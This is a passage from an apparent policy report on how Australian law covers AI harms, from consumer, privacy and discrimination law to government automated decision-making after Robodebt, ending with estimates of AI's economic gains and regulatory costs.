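Her better claim is against the company that provides the agent. If the agent is a service, the company must use due care and skill, and the service must be reasonably fit for any purpose she made known. She told the agent the child's age and the budget, and it got both wrong. She would have to show what she asked for and what the agent bought, but not why the model failed, so a saved copy of the conversation might be enough. To recover the A$190 as well as her subscription fee, she must also show that the failure caused the loss.

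The company might reply that it told her in its terms to check every purchase. Such terms cannot cancel the guarantees, but the guarantee of fitness does not apply if it was unreasonable to rely on the supplier's skill or judgment. A court would have to decide whether it is reasonable to rely on a shopping agent.

Small changes to the facts would change who is liable.

| What went wrong | Who is probably liable | What she must prove |
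|---|---|---|
| The set arrives broken | The retailer | That it is broken, but not why |
| The set is unsafe and burns the child | Its manufacturer, or the importer if the manufacturer has no Australian business | The safety defect, and that it caused the injury |
| The company had advertised that its agent never exceeds a budget | The agent's provider | That the claim was misleading and caused her loss; intention is irrelevant |
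| The agent compared only shops that paid the company | The agent's provider | That she could reasonably have expected to be told |
| A false claim on the retailer's page fooled the agent, and she never saw it | Possibly the retailer | Her loss, and that misleading her software counts as misleading conduct |

Treasury discussed a case like the fourth. A shop's chatbot need not mention that another shop is cheaper, unless the shop has let customers expect a comparison of the whole market. The last row is the most uncertain, because courts developed the law on misleading conduct in cases about people reading advertisements.

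Someone is therefore liable in most versions. But the sum is small, the company holds the technical records, and few people would go to a tribunal over a chemistry set. Australian law may still apply to an overseas provider, as it did to Valve, but she may find it hard to collect. Treasury found no evidence that companies could escape liability by leaving decisions to software, though it accepted that the law might need another look because of agents. In July 2026 ministers promised to examine whether consumer law protects people who let agents buy for them, according to Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities*.

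### Discrimination

Treasury left discrimination to the four federal Acts on age, disability, race and sex. None of the three completed reviews that the Productivity Commission knew of in December 2025 covered those Acts, so no published review had checked them for gaps.

If a hiring program marks down career breaks and so disadvantages women, a woman it rejects has a reasonable case on paper. She need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate, and under the Sex Discrimination Act the employer must prove that its practice was reasonable. But she still has to show that the program disadvantaged women as a group, which is hard when an applicant sees only her own rejection. The Australian Human Rights Commission can try to settle her complaint but cannot order compensation, so if the employer refuses to settle, she has to go to a federal court.

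The maker of the program is harder to hold liable than the employer, because the employer is the one that discriminates. The maker is liable only if it caused, induced, aided or permitted the discrimination, and nobody has tested in court whether selling a biased program is enough.

### Privacy

The Attorney-General's Department completed its review of the Privacy Act in February 2023, after several years of consultation, and made 116 proposals. The review was not mainly about AI, but it identified two gaps in the Act that are important for AI. Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt, so a start-up that feeds customers' details into a chatbot may not break any privacy rule. People also had no general right to an explanation of automated decisions.

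Parliament passed some of the proposals in 2024. Since June 2025, people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless, so they usually can't use this law to sue a company that carelessly leaks their data. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will have to disclose automated decisions, but they need only list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved.

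Under this rule, job applicants who read a supermarket chain's privacy policy will learn that it uses software to screen them. They will get no individual notice, no explanation of the result and no right to have a person reconsider it.

The government proposed further changes in September 2026. According to *Federal government presents proposed updates to privacy laws* (So, 2026), these include a right to have personal information erased and stricter standards for consent. The right to erasure would be difficult to apply to AI. A developer can delete a photograph from its files fairly easily, but removing what a model learned from it is much harder.

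### Medical software and financial services

Medicine has the strongest existing rules. The Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor, predict or treat illness, and the maker must register it before supplying it. The regulator consulted on AI in late 2024 and reported in 2025 that this system was broadly sound but needed clearer definitions of who supplies or manufactures software, better rules for products that change after approval, and a review of exemptions, including some for digital mental health tools.

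Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device depends on what it does. A scribe that only records a consultation and types up the notes is not a medical device, but one that suggests a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned probably is. A software update could move a scribe from one category to the other without the doctor noticing.

At about the same time, the health department consulted separately on other health laws. It emphasised clear responsibilities and guidance more than a new Act for medical AI. Neither review deals with people who ask a general chatbot about chest pain, since the chatbot's developer can say it never intended the product for diagnosis.

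The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services, studied how firms were using AI, not whether the law was adequate. In October 2024 it reported on 624 uses of AI at 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered whether their AI was fair to consumers or biased. One firm used a model it could not explain to predict which borrowers would default. Financial firms already have a general duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly, whatever technology they use, so the regulator's concern was that firms' controls were lagging behind their use of AI. These findings are better evidence than submissions, though they describe practices in December 2023 and cover only a small part of the industry.

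### Deepfakes and elections

The offence of sharing sexual deepfakes, created in 2024, filled a fairly narrow gap, since the eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, could already order people to remove such images. Someone shown in another kind of deepfake, such as a fake endorsement of a diet pill, has to rely on a patchwork of defamation, consumer and privacy law. In November 2025 David Pocock introduced a private senator's bill that would let people sue over deepfakes, according to Dundas Lawyers' *Artificial intelligence law*.

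The Senate's AI committee published an interim report on elections in October 2024. Tom Rogers, the electoral commissioner at the time, had told the committee that his agency had neither the legal powers nor the technical ability to deal with AI-generated falsehoods about the election process. Federal electoral law forbids misleading people about how to cast a vote, but the High Court has read that rule narrowly since 1981. The rule bans a fake video that gives the wrong voting day, but generally not one that shows a candidate admitting to bribery. Consumer law rarely helps either, because it covers only conduct in trade or commerce.

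The committee wanted voluntary codes for labelling AI content in place before the 2025 election. It also asked for a review of stronger options, including a ban on political deepfakes during campaigns, but only in time for the following election, due by 2028. Pocock thought this was too slow. The government had reasons for caution, since the constitution partly protects political communication and a careless ban would also prohibit jokes, such as the AI video of the Queensland premier, Steven Miles, dancing, which the state opposition posted in July 2024 and labelled as AI.

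Little followed at the federal level. A bill on truth in political advertising, introduced in November 2024, lapsed when the election was called. The committee also recommended applying the mandatory guardrails to AI used in elections, but the government later dropped the guardrails.

### Harmful online content

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 mainly let the eSafety Commissioner act against individual pieces of content, such as an abusive post. According to the Australian Parliament's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, an independent review of the Act found that this approach missed harm caused by contact and conduct. For example, a chatbot may harm a lonely teenager by flattering them for hours without producing any message that the Commissioner would order removed.

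The government promised a digital duty of care in November 2024 and introduced the bill in October 2026. The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) explains that providers must give users an online environment in which they are "protected from seriously harmful material and conduct". The Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) had already said that the duty would cover many generative AI services, including chatbots and image generators.

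In November the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined how clear the new standard was, which services it covered, how the bill defined harm, and whether age checks would threaten privacy. It also considered exclusions for public health, public interest and religious material, and complaints about the regulatory burden. A Labor senator chaired the committee, a Greens senator was deputy chair, and their two parties agreed on the final version.

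Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill on 25 November. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the Commissioner can now act against "nudify" apps, platforms must let users turn off their algorithms, and penalties could reach 5 per cent of global revenue. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* reported that the government's original maximum was A$109.2 million. The most important addition for victims is a right to sue. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University quoted by So, said the original plan aimed to prevent harm but gave people who had already suffered it no dedicated route to compensation. Low-risk small businesses are exempt.

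In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) had objected on behalf of an American think tank that the definitions were too broad, that the regulator's powers threatened encryption, and that a right to sue would produce frivolous claims. It is too early to say whether they were right. The Act resolves one of the doubts left by Treasury's review, because a chatbot's provider has duties to its users whether the chatbot is a good or a service. But the Act covers online safety, so it does not help someone rejected by a hiring program.

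### What the reviews found

| Harm and reviewer | Adequate | Unclear | Missing | Changed since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading or faulty products: Treasury | Ban on misleading conduct; repairs and refunds | Whether AI is a good or a service; who the manufacturer is | Nothing that Treasury thought required an AI-specific law | Bill on unfair trading practices; definitions still under discussion |
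| Discrimination: no published review by December 2025 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | No rule specific to AI |
| Privacy: Attorney-General's Department | Basic rules on personal information | What counts as valid consent | Cover for most small businesses; a right to an explanation | Right to sue; disclosure of automated decisions; new proposals |
| Medical software: medicines regulator | Checks before supply | Definitions; products that change after approval | Possibly some exempt products | Mainly guidance |
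| Financial services: corporate regulator | General duties on firms | Not the study's subject | Adequate controls inside many firms | No rule specific to AI |
| Election deception: Senate AI committee | Ban on misleading people about how to vote | How a deepfake ban would fit with other laws | Rules on political deepfakes | Advertising bill lapsed |
| Harmful online content: review of the Online Safety Act | Removal of particular items | – | A duty to prevent harm | Digital Duty of Care |

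### Whether anyone can enforce the law

Critics of the government's approach say that laws are of little use to people who cannot enforce them. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) write in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that there have been almost no test cases on negligence, discrimination or consumer law. They doubt that agencies have the money or coordination to fill the gap.

Some of Treasury's own evidence supports them. In a 2023 survey of consumers who had recently tried to resolve a problem with a purchase, 31 per cent had not resolved it, and a third of the rest were unhappy with the outcome. These were mostly ordinary purchases. AI makes disputes harder because the company can treat the workings of its model as a trade secret.

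The argument is stronger for harms where the unlawful conduct is visible than for those that leave no public evidence, such as bias in a hiring program. Regulators have done fairly well with the visible kind. In 2022 the consumer regulator won penalties against the hotel site Trivago, whose algorithm had misled people about which rooms were cheapest. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of Australian women. Neither case required explaining to a judge how a neural network works.

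Existing laws are also hard to enforce against foreign companies. In 2021 the privacy regulator found that Clearview AI, an American company, had broken Australian law by collecting people's photographs from the internet for facial recognition, and ordered it to stop. Three years later the privacy commissioner decided not to spend more of her office's resources on the company. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s has been hard to enforce even against companies with offices in the country. By August 2026 Facebook and TikTok were facing investigation, according to The Nightly's *Australia social media ban*.

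So far, the government has responded by strengthening enforcement. *Know Your Consumer Rights This Black Friday and Cyber Monday* (Leigh, 2026), an assistant minister's media release, lists maximum consumer-law penalties of A$100 million, more money for the regulator and stronger powers. Higher penalties will deter companies that expect to be caught, but they do not make it easier for the regulator to prove a case.

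Treasury expects the uncertainty to shrink as courts decide more cases, but that will be slow if victims lack the evidence to bring them. One remedy would be to change the burden of proof. Treasury considered an EU proposal that courts should sometimes presume a link between a company's fault and the AI system's failure. It found too little evidence that Australia needed such a rule, and thought that plaintiffs should continue to prove causation. The EU has since abandoned that proposal, but its new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

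This would be less of a departure from existing Australian law than Treasury implied. A supplier that fails to tell an injured consumer who made a product can already be treated as its manufacturer, and an employer must already justify a practice that disadvantages women.

Weak enforcement is a good argument for the parts of the 2024 guardrails that would have produced evidence: telling people about automated decisions, testing for bias and keeping records. On its own, it is a weaker argument for an AI Act, which would also need money and willing regulators. The government could impose the three evidence requirements on hiring software alone by changing discrimination law. So far, Parliament has only required privacy policies to disclose automated decisions.

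## How government itself uses AI

Australian inquiries look closely at the government's own software mainly because of Robodebt, a welfare scheme that used no AI. Government software also warrants scrutiny because a pensioner whose payment the government cuts has nowhere else to go, whereas a job applicant rejected by a supermarket's software can apply to another supermarket. Officials must also act within the powers Parliament gave them and often have to explain their decisions, which is hard if nobody in the office knows how a program reached a result.

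### Robodebt

Australians on welfare benefits have to report what they earn each fortnight, and the benefit falls as their earnings rise. From 2015 the government compared these reports with the yearly incomes employers had reported to the tax office. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, software spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and treated any apparent overpayment as a debt. Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making* describes this averaging as the basis of the scheme.

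The method fails for anyone whose work is irregular. Suppose, with simplified rates, that a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then loses his job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight, but he earns nothing in those months, so he is entitled to all of it. His income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income his benefit would have been only A$50, so the software calculates that the government overpaid him A$450 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. He gets a demand for A$5,850 when he owes nothing, and to contest it he has to find payslips that may be years old.

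The government conceded in 2019 that debts based only on averaging were unlawful. A federal judge later put the total at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, a policy paper by the independent MP Kate Chaney, lists financial hardship, mental distress and, in some cases, links to suicide among the effects. The agency that ran the scheme is now called Services Australia. An AI agent entered its Medicare portal in 2026.

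The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations about automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider one consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under this framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems worked, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit such systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the Commission objected to the government's habit of amending one law at a time, which it called "patching over problems".

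IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Robodebt Royal Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Two of the Commission's 57 recommendations dealt with automated decision-making. The other 55 were mostly about people, including several on legal advice that officials had left in draft and others on how staff treated people on benefits. Better rules for software would have exposed the income averaging sooner, but they would not have made officials act on their lawyers' advice.

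### What the public accounts committee asked and found

In the 2022–23 financial year, federal auditors found that 36 government bodies had adopted emerging technology such as AI, most without a policy for governing it. A year later the number was 56. This prompted the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit to hold its inquiry. With help from the auditors and the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for the public service, the committee asked agencies where their AI came from, what they used it for, and which rules would keep it effective and limit the risks, and 40 agencies replied.

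The March 2025 report of the Parliament of Australia's *Inquiry into the use and governance of artificial intelligence systems* is subtitled "Proceed with caution". The committee's chair, the Labor MP Linda Burney, warned that the technology could soon outpace the government's ability to control it.

The committee found that the government had no common glossary for AI, so one agency might include software in its answer that another left out. There was no complete list elsewhere either. The Attorney-General's Department had told the Senate's AI committee in 2024 that it had not comprehensively audited where federal agencies used automated decisions.

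Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* sets out the committee's four proposals:

1. *Ask the staff.* The annual census of public servants would ask which AI and automated systems they use, for which tasks and decisions, with what training, and how well they understand the risks.
2. *Set up a working group within 12 months.* It would consider an AI law, binding rules for the whole public service, compulsory training and who should enforce the rules. The rules would ban agencies from using AI to watch their own staff and set limits on its part in decisions.
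3. *Create a permanent parliamentary committee on AI* by statute.
4. *Define the technologies clearly* in official guidance, with separate guidance for those that differ significantly.

The census is an easy way to find tools that managers do not know about. It would work less well for a system like Robodebt, because few public servants see the calculations inside a system that sends letters automatically.

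The third proposal is the most ambitious. Parliamentary committees mostly advise, but this one could have vetoed changes to legislative rules on AI and to the public service's own AI rules, as well as appointments to related statutory offices. The public accounts committee already approves the choice of Auditor-General, so there is a precedent for the power over appointments. A veto over rules is harder to defend, since a divided committee could delay an urgent change. The joint committee that Parliament appointed in August 2026 had no such powers and was set up for a single inquiry.

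In October 2025, seven months after the report, the committee's *Government Response* page listed no reply.

### The audit of the tax office

While the committee was working, the Australian National Audit Office, which checks federal agencies on Parliament's behalf, published its first audit of how an agency governs AI. It examined the Australian Taxation Office, a heavy user of technology and the source of the income figures behind Robodebt. In May 2024 the tax office was running 43 AI models it had built itself. Its uses of AI included looking for taxpayers who might not be complying with the law.

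The auditors rated the tax office "partly effective" on governance, on building and deploying models, and on monitoring them. Their main findings were:

- The tax office had not completed the data ethics assessments its own rules required for 74 per cent of the models, or about 32 of the 43.
- Its central managers could not see enough of its AI use to govern it properly.
- No defined process set out who tested, reviewed and approved a model before release.
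- For the 14 models it had deployed since July 2023, the auditors found no evidence of continuing checks on performance.
- For its models dealing with work-related expenses, it had considered two possible biases, but it did not report a baseline that would show what difference the models made.

The tax office accepted all seven recommendations and planned to have a system for monitoring its models by December 2026. It also called itself a leading agency in data governance. If that is right, other agencies may well be in a worse position.

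The auditors examined how the tax office managed its models but did not test the models themselves. The Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, said her office was still building the skills to do that. The audit does not show that any taxpayer got a wrong bill, but an agency that does not monitor a model is unlikely to notice when it starts to go wrong.

### The rules that now bind agencies

The first version of the government's AI policy for agencies took effect on 1 September 2024. Agencies had 90 days to name an accountable official, who would carry out the policy and report new high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, according to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. They had six months to publish a statement on their use of AI. Staff training was only "strongly recommended", according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use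 AI*.

The second version, the Australian Government's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), replaced it on 15 December 2025. Agencies must now:

- keep an accountable official and tell the Digital Transformation Agency who it is
- publish a transparency statement and update it at least once a year
- decide on a strategy for adopting AI and explain it to staff
- name a person responsible for each use of AI that the policy covers
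- assess the impact of such uses according to their risk.

A transparency statement has eight required elements. The agency must explain why it uses AI, classify the uses, say whether the public deals with AI directly, describe how it monitors its systems and protects people, and address its compliance with the policy and with legislation. It must also give a contact and the date of the last update. Readers can learn from a statement that an agency uses AI to detect fraud, for example, but not whether AI flagged a particular person's file.

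The policy binds departments and other bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. It does not bind agencies with their own legal identity, such as the National Disability Insurance Agency. That agency runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support, and is introducing automated tools to decide who qualifies and for how much.

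The policy also covers only AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its input how to produce a result. It therefore excludes any tool that follows fixed rules, however important the result. Robodebt, which divided a yearly income by a number of fortnights, would almost certainly have fallen outside the policy.

### How well agencies have complied

There is little evidence on compliance. The best available comes from the Australian Public Service (APS) AI Tracker, a website that records changes to agencies' statements and uses AI models to summarise them. It shows what an agency has published, but not whether the agency does what it promises.

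In January 2026, five weeks after the new version took effect, the social services department listed most of its duties as still "in development", with due dates running to December, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. This was not necessarily a breach so early in the process. The Prime Minister's department, which led the rapid review of the Medicare incident, replaced its statement dated 28 February 2025 with one dated 1 May 2026, fourteen months later, though the policy requires a yearly update. The APS AI Tracker's *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* recorded the new text only in September.

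The home affairs department, which handles immigration, has made one of the clearer promises. It says no AI system will make an administrative decision about a person without human review, and it now keeps a register of its AI systems (APS AI Tracker's *Department of Home Affairs*).

Until October 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy, stated that it did not use AI for any of its functions. It then published a new statement listing uses that included summarising documents and managing cases, but left the date of the update as "XXXXX", as the APS AI Tracker's *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner* shows. The office will also oversee a new duty on agencies and companies to disclose automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). That duty applies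 whether or not the software uses AI, so it will cover some systems that the AI policy does not.

### The Senate's recommendations and the promised law

The Australian Senate's AI committee included a chapter called *Automated decision-making* in its 2024 report. Anton van den Hengel, an AI professor, argued that bias is easier to find in a machine than in a person, because "you can ask a machine how biased it is". The ADM+S Centre replied that attempts to correct bias in a system's output had not yet proved effective. The two claims are compatible, since one is about finding bias and the other is about correcting it. Testing a model for bias can be simple, but an agency has to do it, and the tax office often had not even finished its ethics assessments.

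The Law Council wanted some government decisions reserved for humans. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare groups, wanted anyone affected by an automated decision to get reasons they could understand and a fair chance to challenge it. The senators broadly agreed. Recommendation 11 was to carry out the Privacy Act review's proposals on automated decisions, including a right to ask how an organisation reached one. Recommendation 12 was to carry out the Royal Commission's two recommendations in line with the planned guardrails for high-risk AI.

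The Australian Government answered both recommendations in its formal response of March 2026. On Recommendation 11, it cited the new disclosure rule but said it was still "considering" the right to ask for an explanation, a step back from September 2023, when it had agreed to that right. On Recommendation 12, it said the Attorney-General's Department was developing a framework law for automated decisions in government services. The law would be technology-neutral, so it would cover systems like Robodebt. The government had accepted both of the Commission's recommendations, but it did not describe a body to audit the systems. By then it had also dropped the guardrails that the law was supposed to fit.

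The Attorney-General's Department finished consulting on the framework for automated decision-making in January 2025. It spoke to 46 interested people and organisations and received more than 40 submissions, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). Yet in July 2026, ministers again promised to "develop" a framework in *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues). Tim Ayres, the industry minister, spoke of a "clear code of practice" and of always having a person in the chain of decision-making, according to Ikonomou's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. It is not clear whether he meant a code made under a new law or one in place of a law.

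Tired of waiting, Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. With some exceptions, they could not automate decisions that call for judgment. As a private member's bill, it is more likely to put pressure on ministers than to become law.

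Chaney's main example was aged care. For most of a year, an automated tool decided how much support older people received at home, and staff could not override a result they thought wrong. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the government gave way only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate. Chaney said the fix covered only "clearly incorrect" results, and only in aged care. She accepted that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent. The tool may well have been right in most cases, but the fault was that nobody could correct it when it was wrong.

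Welfare penalties are another example. In October 2026, the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of the most severe automated penalties for people on benefits. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of errors in the computer system and failures to apply social security policy properly. The department said it was making the necessary changes to the system and improving training. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions (Brookes 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). The framework law would give advocates a standard to hold the department to, but more than three years after the Royal Commission reported, the government has not introduced it.

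### Canada's directive

Canada has had a similar rule, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, since April 2019. It binds federal departments and is separate from the AI bill that lapsed in 2025. Before a department uses software to make or help make a decision about someone, it must answer a standard questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels based on its likely effect on such things as people's rights, health and finances. Higher levels carry stricter duties.

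| | Canada's directive | Australia's AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Any that makes or helps make administrative decisions | Only AI, whatever the task |
| Check before use | Impact assessment, with the result published | Impact assessment, according to risk |
| Human role | A person makes the final decision at the top two levels | Depends largely on each agency's commitments |
| What the person affected learns | That software is involved, and the reasons for the decision | The agency's general approach to AI |
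| Legal status | Binding on departments, but not a statute | The same |

The ADM+S Centre told the Senate committee that the directive was an appealing model for Australia, but was concerned that it did not ban the most dangerous uses. Another weakness is that departments score their own systems, so a department that wants to avoid the stricter duties has a reason to play down the risks.

Under the Canadian rules, a scheme like Robodebt should have scored highly, because it demanded thousands of dollars from people with little money. A person would then have had to approve each debt, although an official who trusted the averaging might have approved them all. Publishing an assessment that described the method would probably have helped more, because welfare lawyers could have challenged the averaging before the letters went out. The Australian government kept its own lawyers' early doubts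 about averaging private.

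## How large the economic gains are and what they mean for workers

Supporters of light regulation say that AI will make Australians richer and that strict rules could delay or shrink the gain. The best-known estimate, from the Productivity Commission's December 2025 report, is about A$116 billion in extra output after ten years. The Commission published its calculations, so anyone can see which assumptions the figure depends on.

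Economists measure productivity in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Multifactor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital (equipment, buildings, software) explains. A bakery that buys a second oven and bakes more bread per hour worked has raised its labour productivity. If it finds a way to bake more with the same staff and oven, it has raised its multifactor productivity as well. Both have grown slowly in Australia. In 2023–24, labour productivity in the market sector rose 1.1 per cent and multifactor productivity 0.1 per cent, according to a policy brief from the Parliament of Australia.

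### From tasks to A$116 billion

The Commission started from a pessimistic American estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and changed two of his assumptions. Its calculation has seven steps.

1. *Find the tasks AI could help with.* Acemoglu put these at 20 per cent of all tasks, using research on language models and image-recognition software. The Commission kept his figure.
2. *Estimate how often using AI would pay.* Acemoglu's answer was 23 per cent of those tasks. The Commission chose 70 per cent, so AI would change 14 per cent of all tasks.
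3. *Estimate the labour saved.* Two well-known studies suggested an average of 27 per cent. Acemoglu cut this to 21.5 per cent to allow for harder tasks, and the Commission agreed.
4. *Add savings on equipment.* A programmer who finishes sooner also frees up a laptop and a desk. The Commission assumed that half of all uses would save 21.5 per cent on labour and capital together. The other half would save only labour, which accounts for 53 per cent of output, so their overall saving would be 11.4 per cent. The average is 16.4 per cent.
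5. *Multiply.* A 16.4 per cent saving on 14 per cent of tasks raises multifactor productivity by 2.3 per cent over the decade.
6. *Convert to labour productivity.* More efficient firms have a reason to invest in more equipment, which raises output per hour further. The Commission allowed for this by dividing 2.3 by labour's 53 per cent share, which gives 4.3 per cent.
7. *Apply that to the economy.* Australia's gross domestic product (GDP) was A$2.67 trillion in 2023–24, and 4.3 per cent of it is A$116 billion, or A$4,400 a person.

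The Commission's estimate of extra GDP "over the next decade" is not a ten-year total but an annual gain, equal to 4.3 per cent of one year's GDP, that the economy would reach by the end of the decade. Labour productivity would grow about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than without AI, which would be a large improvement on growth of 1.1 per cent a year.

Only about A$61 billion of the A$116 billion comes directly from AI making work more efficient. The rest comes from extra investment, which somebody has to pay for, so households would gain less than A$116 billion.

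### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows what happens to the total when one assumption changes and the others stay as the Commission set them.

| Assumption changed | Extra GDP a year after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | A$116 billion |
| Using AI pays for 23 per cent of suitable tasks | A$38 billion |
| Using AI pays for 50 per cent | A$83 billion |
| Using AI pays for 90 per cent | A$149 billion |
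| AI saves only labour | A$80 billion |
| AI always saves labour and equipment | A$152 billion |
| No extra investment follows | A$61 billion |

Using Acemoglu's figures for both points that the Commission changed gives an estimate of A$26 billion, which is also the Commission's figure for the lowest of the studies it reviewed.

The 70 per cent in step 2 affects the result most, and it is also the weakest part of the calculation. It is the midpoint of 50 and 90 per cent, which come from two studies. One found that half of suitable image-recognition tasks would be worth automating within a decade if computing costs fell about 22 per cent a year, even if each firm had to build its own system. The other found that 88 per cent would be worth automating at 2022 prices if a single product served the whole United States, and the Commission rounded this up to 90.

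Both numbers measure how often AI would be profitable, but the Commission assumed that firms would take up every profitable use. It had a good argument that AI is profitable, since a premium chatbot subscription cost about A$40 a month, while a 1 per cent rise in the average worker's output was worth A$150. Yet in early 2025, according to the government's adoption tracker, only 33 per cent of firms with up to four employees had adopted AI, compared with 82 per cent of firms with 200 to 500. If adoption depended only on profitability, the rate among the smallest firms should have been much higher.

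Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The studies behind the time savings mostly tested early models, and the Commission noted that newer ones had begun to help with complex legal work, which earlier models could not improve. The Commission also left out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than any time saved on existing tasks. An American survey found that workers using AI were already saving time equal to 1.4 per cent of all hours worked in 2024. If all of that time became extra output, the gain would be about a third of what the Commission expected over ten years.

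The Commission reviewed studies that forecast multifactor productivity gains of between 0.5 and 13 per cent over a decade. The highest figure comes from comparing AI with past technological revolutions. Studies that add up gains from individual tasks, as the Commission did, included estimates of 2.9 per cent for Europe, 5.7 per cent for Canada and 6.8 per cent for the United States. The Commission concluded that a gain above 2.3 per cent was likely but very uncertain. It therefore meant its A$116 billion figure as a cautious estimate, but others have since repeated it as if it were a forecast.

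Alex Antic, an AI strategist at UNSW Canberra, objected in The Policymaker that the projections were speculative, relied on infrastructure, skills and adoption that Australia lacked, and ignored the harm from misuse and social disruption. He has a point about adoption, for the reasons above. He is also right that the method misses most of this harm, because GDP measures what a country produces. If a deepfake scam empties a pensioner's bank account, GDP stays the same, and it may rise if she hires a lawyer.

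### How the business estimates compare

Several other estimates arrive at nearly the same total but differ on when it will be reached. OpenAI expects AI to add A$115 billion a year by 2030, with 70 per cent of it coming from higher productivity. *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (Hollingworth, 2024) reports the same annual figure from Microsoft, along with 200,000 jobs. The Productivity Commission expected gains to reach that amount only by the mid-2030s.

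*The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia*, by the consultancy EY (2026), puts the gain at between A$95 billion and A$116 billion by 2036. The top figure matches the Commission's, but EY measured against a larger future economy. As a share of GDP, EY's gain is 2.6 to 3.2 per cent, compared with the Commission's 4.3 per cent. EY's estimate of the multifactor productivity gain, 2.0 to 2.4 per cent, is close to the Commission's, so most of the difference in GDP gains comes from how much extra output each expected higher productivity to produce.

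| Who made the estimate | Size of the gain | When |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity Commission | 4.3 per cent on labour productivity, about 0.4 points a year | Over ten years |
| EY | 2.6 to 3.2 per cent of GDP | By 2036 |
| OpenAI | A$115 billion a year | By 2030 |
| Commonwealth Bank | 0.8 to 1.0 points a year on labour productivity | If a country adopts AI deeply and widely |
| Treasury | Up to 1.2 per cent a year on productivity | By 2030 |

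The bank's figure, from CommBank's *AI can lift Australia's growth* (2026), is about double the Commission's annual rate, but it describes what successful countries could achieve without predicting that Australia will be one of them. The Treasury figure, from a brief to the Treasurer that Michael West Media's *Treasury tips AI as key driver of productivity growth* (2026) reported in September, is about three times the Commission's. Treasury warned that estimates vary greatly and that the benefits could take decades to appear.

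OpenAI and Microsoft sell AI, and consultancies earn money by advising on it, so they have reasons to prefer large estimates. But EY's percentage gain is smaller than the Commission's, and the highest annual rate in the table comes from the government's economists. In June the Commission's chair, Danielle Wood, repeated the report's estimate that AI could add 4 per cent to labour productivity over the decade and said "not much else" would do as much, according to CommBank's *AI, investment and regulatory reform key to lifting Australia's flat productivity* (2026).

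### What regulation would cost

The Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy, but not how much regulation would reduce that gain. It acknowledged that it had been unable to estimate the effect of AI reforms directly. None of the other major reports appears to have done this either, so the A$116 billion figure does not show what the 2024 guardrails or an AI Act would cost.

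Most of the Commission's evidence on cost came from the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which is at best a rough comparison. Besides the falls in investment and new apps, it cited a survey that found companies with at least 5,000 employees spent an average of more than US$3 million preparing for the law. Smaller firms bore a heavier burden relative to their size. Another study found that the profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points.

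An appendix on privacy in the same report gives a better guide to compliance costs in Australia. The Commission estimated that about 10,000 businesses with a turnover of at least A$50 million together spend roughly A$2 billion a year complying with the Privacy Act, with a reasonable upper limit of A$9 billion. It could not estimate the costs for smaller firms covered by the Act, or the cost of products that businesses never launched because of it. If AI rules cost large firms the same A$2 billion, compliance would equal less than 2 per cent of the expected gain.

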